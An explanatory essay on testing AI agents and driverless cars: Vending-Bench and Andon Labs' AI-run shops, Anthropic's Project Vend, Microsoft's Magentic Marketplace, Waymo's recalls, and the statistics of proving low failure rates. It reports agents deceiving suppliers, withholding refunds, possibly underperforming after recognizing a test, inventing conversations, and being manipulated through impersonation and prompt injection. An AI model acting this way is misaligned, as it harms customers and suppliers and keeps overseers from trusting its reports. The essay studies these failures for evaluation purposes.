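A trial in a working business shows how an agent handles customer requests that no test designer thought to include. Running a small shop is a well-documented case because Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, has both simulated the job and tried it for real. It has put agents in charge of vending machines in offices and, since April 2026, of a shop on a San Francisco street.

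### Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business run by a language-model agent, which starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The agent has to find products that sell, order them, set prices and keep the machine stocked. It can send emails, search the web, and check its stock and cash. A second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the money. The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it can keep notes. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

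OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real suppliers. A formula determines how much customers buy, so they can't ask for a discount. Each product has a normal price, usual daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink normally costs $2, sells ten a day and has an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, which is 20% more, sales fall by 30% to seven a day. The program also adjusts sales for the weather, the date and the variety of products, then adds random noise.

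Each model had five runs, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. A person who played once, for five hours, reached $844.

Most collapses began when an agent read a delivery date in an email and tried to stock the goods on the morning of that date, before they had arrived. Checking the stock again later would have solved the problem, but some models lost track of the task. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. A full memory doesn't seem to explain these collapses, since Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory had filled.

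Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and counts only the money the agent has at the end. This version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074). Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (± $2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 (± $1,181), so a few more runs could easily reverse their order. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's average.

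An agent can reach a high balance by running a business dishonestly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The test's instructions tell models to do whatever it takes to maximize their balance, so the models may behave better under a real shop's rules. But a developer who compared only the balances would miss this conduct or even reward it, since withholding a refund keeps the balance higher.

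One model may have scored lower because it recognized the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details of the customer formula from the published paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and ranked 12th. It is unclear whether its suspicion caused the small orders and weak bargaining.

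### Project Vend's first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, searched the web, kept notes and talked with customers on Slack. Its email tool could not send messages to the outside world. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler.

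The shop lost money. Claudius made some of its mistakes without any pressure from customers. For example, it told them for a time to pay into an account it had invented, and it did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online.

Other losses began with customer requests. One employee requested a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius offered metal cubes for less than they cost. A large purchase of these cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked Claudius into discount codes and free goods. When one of them questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all the customers, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

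The strangest episode began on March 31, when Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

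### What changed in the second phase

The shop did much better in the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Claudius, the agent running the shop, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It now had customer records, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering, and it could always see what each item had cost. A person still had to approve its purchases. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them.

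Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But the new agent tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite the new agent. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so neither was a good check on the other.

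It is hard to say how much each change helped, because Anthropic altered the model, tools and instructions over the same period, and its employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Nubank's A/B tests avoided this last problem because the old and new agents served customers at the same time.

Employees found new ways to mislead the agents. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until someone told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, to have the votes of a whole part of the organization. Claudius accepted the claim and, after another suggestion, announced that a staff member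 named Mihir was the new chief executive.

### Other offices, a newsroom and a street shop

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. One agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. When asked how it ordered from Amazon, another described in detail a tool it did not have.

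In another case, the fault was in the connection between Slack and the agent, which showed the agent only users' names. Some users exploited this by copying the profile of an Andon Labs employee, and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to approve the order, so the trial revealed the weakness without anyone receiving a computer.

Anthropic also invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to test its system. Futurism writes that the agents there started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters talked the shopkeeper into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

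At Andon Market, the street shop, an agent called Luna had more to do. It received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hired people to work in the shop. It kept ordering candles, and its scheduling errors closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had to be reminded of the policy it had written.

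The shop had lost about $13,000 in its early months, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and it was still losing money in September. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. The rent of $7,500 a month accounts for half of that, so a good human manager might have struggled too.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent and run their own online businesses. Eight of the listed businesses had made 11 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. These losses show that a profit in the Vending-Bench simulation is poor evidence of a profit elsewhere. They don't prove that Vending-Bench scores are meaningless, because the online businesses differ from the simulated one and have to attract customers from nothing.

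### Which real failures had the simulation shown?

Backlund and Petersson published the original Vending-Bench about a month before Claudius opened its shop, so the benchmark's results can serve as a rough forecast of how the shop would do.

| Failure in the real shops | Had the original simulation shown it? |
|---|---|
| Prices too low | Yes, GPT-4o mini sold many items but charged too little |
| Unnecessary orders | Yes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new goods while it had stock in storage |
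| A false belief that grows into a crisis | Yes, in several models |
| Discounts and gifts for customers who ask | No, the customers could not send messages |
| Trusting a false identity or an invented vote | No |
| Agreeing to an illegal contract or wage | No |
| Errors in staff schedules | No, the business had no employees |

The simulation was better at revealing trouble an agent can get into by itself. One of its agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, accused a supplier of withholding goods that had arrived and threatened legal action with one second's notice. Claudius's quarrel over restocking was similar but milder. The failures that the simulation did not reveal mostly depended on people who could talk to the agent, or on duties that the simulated business did not have.

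Confusion about delivery times also mattered more in the simulation than in practice. It caused many of the simulated collapses, but Anthropic does not list it among Claudius's main failures. It may have helped that the real agent could ask Andon Labs' staff what had arrived.

Andon Labs drew on its real shops when it designed Vending-Bench 2. This is a good use of a trial, because once designers know a failure exists, they can simulate it repeatedly. However, the new version can't show whether they have anticipated the next failure.

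### Markets where agents deal with other agents

A business agent may also have to bargain with agents that work for someone else. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Andon Labs found no collusion among the models, but four games are too few to rule it out.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows more controlled experiments. Some language-model agents act for customers who want a meal or home repairs, and others act for businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, compare proposals and pay. The researchers set in advance what each customer wants and how much the customer values it, so they can compare the agents' purchases with the best ones available.

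The strongest models came close to the best possible result when search worked perfectly, but did worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A trial in a real market could easily miss this bias, because nobody there knows which offer would have suited the customer best.

The researchers also had some businesses use false credentials, fake popularity and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these tactics, while prompt injections led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the manipulative businesses. These results are for models from 2025, but a developer can rerun the same market with newer ones, which isn't possible with a month in a real office.

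Testing across countries is harder to standardize. In 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes held a joint exercise on agents, with participants from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led those on cybersecurity. The institutes mainly wanted to work out how to run such tests consistently, so the exercise is weak evidence about which models are safer. Liu and colleagues' results show why such tests are needed. GPT-5's tool-call errors roughly doubled when users wrote in Chinese instead of English, a problem that a shop could easily miss if it tested its agent only in English.

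### Why these trials can't give a failure rate

Anthropic's employees began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and Andon Labs reports several such attempts a day at most of its locations. These attempts help find weaknesses, but they also make failures more frequent than they would be with ordinary customers. Similarly, an insurance agent fails more often when it receives more of the rare claims it handles badly.

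Friendly customers can make an agent look better than it is. When Anthropic's employees lost interest in discounts, Claudius would have given fewer of them even if its judgment had not improved. Customers also copy one another. The orders for metal cubes all came from one joke, so a hundred of them would be much weaker evidence than a hundred unrelated orders.

A month in one shop is also only a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in three of its five simulated runs and lost money in the other two, although it started each with the same cash and instructions. If real shops vary as much, one good month is weak evidence that the next will be good. Robotaxi companies can divide their crashes by the miles driven, but published accounts of these shops seldom give the number of requests the agents handled correctly. To measure a failure rate, a shop's operators would have to record every request,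 including the uneventful ones, and serve customers like those they expect after release.

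## What did staged release catch and miss in driverless taxis?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, can provide the kind of record that the shops could not. It reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, and operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It must also report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo often explains in these filings what a car detected, what it did next and how the company responded, so readers can ask why the preparation missed a particular failure.

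### From a closed course to public freeways

Waymo tests new software in simulation and on a closed course in California, where staff can stage dangerous encounters. It then moves to public roads in steps. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company said it would begin in Germany by mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. In earlier cities, Waymo's employees were the first to ride without a driver. Selected members of the public followed, and then the service opened more widely.

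The company repeated the same steps for freeways. Employees began riding without a driver on Phoenix freeways in early 2024, and paying customers followed in November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes that public launch, which covered Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles and was limited to customers who had chosen a freeway setting in the app. Waymo also expands its service by type of user. Teenagers could ride alone in Phoenix from summer 2025, in Nashville from September 2026 and in six more cities from December.

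Waymo's 2020 account of how it approves releases describes the kinds of evidence its staff weigh, including hazard analysis, staged scenarios and simulated deployments, in which new software drives through a large set of recorded situations. The account does not give the scores a release has to reach, so outsiders can't check whether a particular release reached them.

California adds its own checks. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and it approves each company's operating scope. Companies that test must report every year how often safety drivers took control, according to the DMV.

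In January 2026, a judge at the state's Public Utilities Commission asked whether a company should have to submit a new 30-day attestation when it changes its operating scope, for example by adding freeways. Waymo (2026) replied that this made sense for new companies but not for "expansions and other incremental modifications" by companies with experience on the road. Within three months, its cars were driving into freeway construction zones. A 30-day requirement might not have prevented this, because the public had been using the freeway service for about five months by then. But the failures weaken the argument that adding a new type of road is an incremental change for a company with experience on city streets.

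### Rare events in the Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator for practicing situations that its cars seldom or never encounter. It adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to driving and generates camera images with matching lidar data (distances measured by laser). Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users, or describe the weather they want. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a flooded residential street.

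Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of video than Waymo's cars have recorded, so it can depict an elephant or a tornado. As with any learned world model, its scenes can look convincing but get the physics wrong. Waymo's announcement didn't include figures for how much this practice reduces failures on real roads.

The failures that led to Waymo's recalls involved school buses, standing water, traffic cones and police officers, all familiar to its engineers.

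### A software update that sent cars past school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus retracted its arm. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On August 20, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes wrongly calculated that the car was in a school bus's way, so the car drove on to make room. Because the fault came from the interaction between the new prediction method and the existing feature, Waymo's engineers could have tested each thoroughly on its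 own and still missed it, unless they repeated enough school-bus tests with the two running together.

The gradual release didn't reveal the fault either. Waymo had installed the software across much of its fleet by mid-September, before the first failure it knows of. A partial release can reveal only problems that a small group of cars encounters and someone notices.

Waymo's engineers found the cause of the behavior in October and wrote a fix. After validating it, the company installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but Waymo owns them and had already updated them, so none had to be taken to a garage. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

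NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a Waymo in Georgia passed a school bus near students who were getting off. School Transportation News reports that the agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were adding about 2 million a week. If a failure is frequent enough for a bystander to film, a fleet this large has probably had others that nobody filmed.

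Waymo said the repair made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But CBT News reports that the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them in November, and then another on December 1. Some of the November violations may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but if Waymo had updated every car by November 17, as it told the regulator, the December one can't have. The district asked the company to stop operating around schools at the start and end of the day. It described a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student was still in the road, in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

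On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the repair had worked. Waymo had declared the hazard repaired, but most of the incidents identified in NHTSA's investigation occurred after the repair was complete. The repair may still have made the cars pass buses less often per mile. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas the query came almost a year after the repair, and Waymo's fleet grew during that year. There could therefore have been more incidents in total even at a lower rate. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which NHTSA is trying to determine.

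### Floodwater that the car had detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but drove in, and the flood carried it off the road. Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the city on April 4, according to Traffic Technology Today.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for floodwater on higher-speed roads, and doesn't explain why the software responded this way. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so the developers may have had a reason to prefer slowing down. The failure was in the decision to keep driving, because the car had already detected the water. More pictures of floods would not have corrected that decision unless the simulation also showed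 what happens when a car drives into one.

Waymo reduced the cars' operating scope on the day of the accident. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads where flooding was likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed.

The restriction soon proved inadequate. SFist (2026) reports that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. A weather-based limit works only if the company can predict where water will collect, and one blocked drain can flood a street that looks safe on a map. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

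### Construction zones on freeways

Well before it opened its freeway service, Waymo knew that construction could confuse its cars. In June 2024, a Phoenix police officer stopped one driving in an oncoming lane. Waymo blamed "inconsistent" construction signs, according to The Verge's *Police pulled over a Waymo car for driving in the oncoming lane*.

The table shows the freeway incidents in Waymo's 2026 recalls. The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later counts come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

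| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | Reviewed from April 20 |
| April 19 | 5 | Temporary freeway restrictions, then better information about planned closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Freeway service paused, software updated from June 16, service resumed from June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Narrower operating scope |
| November 9 | 3 | Freeway service stopped nationwide after California's ban |

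The incidents called for different repairs. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, so better information about planned closures was a reasonable response. In May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A list of planned closures would not correct the software's priorities.

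The broader June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the company finished updating them on June 29. The closed-lane incidents began again about three months later.

In early November, a Waymo also tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. The car briefly used the shoulder before police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars in a rolling roadblock weave slowly across all the lanes so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. There are no cones or signs, so a driver has to infer the instruction from how the police drive.

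California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The DMV said "recurring incursions" into active construction zones were an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo stopped freeway service across the country and, on November 19, filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that freeway testing continues with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo has therefore returned to an earlier stage of its release process.

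Staged release limited the harm. Waymo could stop driving on a whole type of road without closing its service, and it reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents. But the company kept expanding other parts of the service during the incidents. In late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). More territory means more construction zones, although the additions did not necessarily include freeways.

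### Why did the quick repairs keep failing?

In June 2026, the safety engineer Philip Koopman, a longtime critic of the industry's methods, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the incidents with school buses, floods and construction zones formed a pattern. Each time, he writes, Waymo continued operating after a quick repair and then had more incidents. He thinks the company should have begun an urgent review after the first construction incident on April 11, instead of meeting nine days later. He also warns that temporary restrictions are hard to get right because a company must keep track of real-world hazards as they change.

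Koopman chose his three cases because the repairs had failed. Waymo may have made many quick repairs that stayed out of the news because they worked, so the cases don't show how often its repairs fail. But his doubts about the next repair proved justified when the closed-lane incidents resumed in the autumn. That failure was arguably worse than the earlier ones, since it followed a full recall and several weeks of work on the software.

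Any company that repairs a rare failure can mistake a failed repair for a successful one, as the hotfix for school buses shows. To use invented numbers, suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, and a repair removes the cause of 80% of those errors. The new rate is one in 5,000. A validation test with 500 buses would then have about a 90% chance of producing no failures, because 0.9998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. But if the fleet meets 50,000 stopped buses during a school year, it will still pass about ten of them illegally.

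### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall on November 19, again covering 4,488 vehicles, after a collision on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signaled it to, but passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

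The company had dealt with hand signals before. Waymo (2024) listed obeying a crossing guard among the common scenarios that its cars could handle. This case was difficult because the order to stop still applied after the officer disappeared from view, so a car had to remember the order to act correctly.

If the officer stays visible throughout a simulation, a policy that remembers the order and one that responds only to what it currently sees would both stop and wait. To tell them apart, the test has to hide the officer after the order is given. The public accounts don't show whether Waymo had such a test, but the failure is consistent with designers having imagined an officer giving the order but not then going out of view.

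The repair took longer than the others. Waymo began installing it in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Hogan points to related cases that remain difficult, such as someone other than a police officer directing traffic, or an officer whose detour leads to a freeway the car is not allowed to use.

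### A power cut and a queue for human help

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request for confirmation and waits for the answer before proceeding.

This worked for the first few hours. Waymo writes in its filing to the Public Utilities Commission that, from about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual number. Remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo notes that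 some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose 20 remote workers each need one minute per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If the cars send 1,500 an hour, 300 requests are waiting after the first hour, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes. The system fails because many cars need the same help at once, even though every worker is performing normally and each car is following a cautious rule.

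Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights, but apparently not for hundreds of cars meeting them at once and asking staff for confirmation. A test with a few cars would not have revealed this problem, however realistic its dark traffic lights were. The early stages of a release can miss it too, because a small fleet rarely overloads its support staff. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

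City records show delays to emergency services that are missing from the company's figures. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian news article, summarizes an investigation by *Fast Company*, which found that one stopped Waymo had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another held up a fire crew on its way to the burning substation that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves.

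### How do Waymo's crash rates compare with human drivers'?

Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company divides the number of its crashes of a given severity by its driverless miles, then compares this rate with a human rate, which it estimates from police reports in the areas where it operates. An earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries over 56.7 million miles. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were very few such crashes.

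Even the lower end of that range would be a large improvement. The main objections are about what the number represents. Waymo compiled it, and the human rate depends on assumptions, such as how many crashes are never reported to the police. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober, careful driver in a new car would be a harder standard. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars operate and can withdraw them from flooded areas or freeways, while people often have to drive anyway. Koopman has argued that it is too early to draw conclusions about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries.

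Whether a driverless taxi seems safer than a human driver can depend on which human driver it is compared with. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports Waymo's claim that its car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child considerably harder. That may be true of a driver traveling at the same speed, but one who had already slowed down because of the nearby elementary school might not have hit the child at all. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating.

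Crash rates also leave out failures that don't end in a crash. The 11 freeway incidents in the autumn and the delayed ambulance didn't affect Waymo's crash rate. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymos, according to GSMinfo, and the city's emergency department records dozens of incidents a month. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. The mayor's office has concluded that robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones.

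### How can a good average hide repeated failures?

Rare situations have little effect on an average, even when a car handles them very badly. Suppose a robotaxi has 5% of the human rate of serious crashes in ordinary driving. In unusual conditions, which make up 0.1% of its miles, it has ten times the human rate. Its overall rate, as a share of the human one, is

0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06.

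The company could truthfully report 94% fewer serious crashes, even though its cars would be ten times as dangerous as a human driver in unusual conditions. If the cars did as well in those conditions as in ordinary ones, the reduction would be 95%, so fixing the problem would improve the overall figure by only one percentage point.

Waymo's freeway incidents were also rare compared with the size of its service. At 500,000 rides a week, the company completed about 2.9 million rides in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, so the 11 incidents amount to one in roughly 260,000 rides. The rate per freeway ride was higher, because many rides never use a freeway, and the rate per closed lane, which matters most to a construction crew, was higher still.

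Failures in a fleet also tend to cluster. All 13 incidents in the June recall happened on three days, seven of them on one day in one region. Human drivers make mistakes for many reasons, so one driver's error at a set of cones is a poor predictor of the next driver's. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the error as long as the cones stay in place. A crew could therefore face several Waymos in one shift, even if the average crew never meets any.

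The benefits and risks may also affect different people. Passengers gain most from a low crash rate on ordinary streets, while closed lanes are dangerous mainly for the people working in them. California's ban left most of Waymo's service running and removed the part that endangered those workers. The most useful figure for such a decision would be the share of closed lanes that the cars handled correctly, but it can't be calculated from the recall reports, which include the number of failures but not the number of closed lanes the cars encountered.

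## How much testing would establish a failure rate?

Anyone with a count of those closed lanes could calculate how often Waymo's cars failed. Interpreting a run of successes is harder. As with the school-bus repair, a car can pass every test and still fail later, so a clean record only rules out failure rates so high that a mistake would almost certainly have appeared by then.

### The rule of three

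Let *p* be the probability of failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

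Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a test of this length would have no failures less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

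Ruling out failure rates above one in 10 million takes about 30 million clean runs. A developer who stops at one million will probably never see a failure that common, since the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

An agent that then handled 10 million requests a day would fail about once a day.

One failure during the test raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developers need 47 million runs instead of 30 million. If they repair the fault rather than continue the test, they have a new version, which needs 30 million runs of its own without a failure.

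The rule also requires test cases that represent real use and a checker that detects every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Counting repeated runs as independent tests can cause a much larger error. If an agent always gives the same result in the same scenario, running 20 scenarios 50 times each provides only 20 independent results, and the upper bound is 14% instead of 0.3%.

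### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to cars, treating each mile as a run. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

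This figure is a minimum. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of passing the test. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed when failures do occur. The figures in the table are for 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
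|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11.3 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows because measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events, and at the human rate, 96 deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles.

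Current fleets collect miles much faster. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. At that rate of 50.7 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 43 years and 11.3 billion would take 56.

Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to driving without failures, and the company's percentages imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death. Its summary doesn't list deaths separately. The comparison would also be uneven because the human death rate covers all American roads, while Waymo drives in selected cities.

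Waymo has already driven enough miles to provide evidence about serious injuries. It estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes of this severity over the same distance, a gap far too large to be chance if its estimate of the human rate is sound. However, it drove these miles while carrying customers, so the evidence came after release. Kalra and Paddock doubted that any method could fully establish safety beforehand, and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates. They also note that the human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a comparison that takes decades may use an outdated human rate.

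### Can testing show that software almost never fails?

Some software has to be far more reliable than a human driver. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, which are allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system that failed at exactly that rate would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

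The two NASA researchers also examined ways to shorten the test, including extrapolating from how the failure rate falls with each repair. In their example program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

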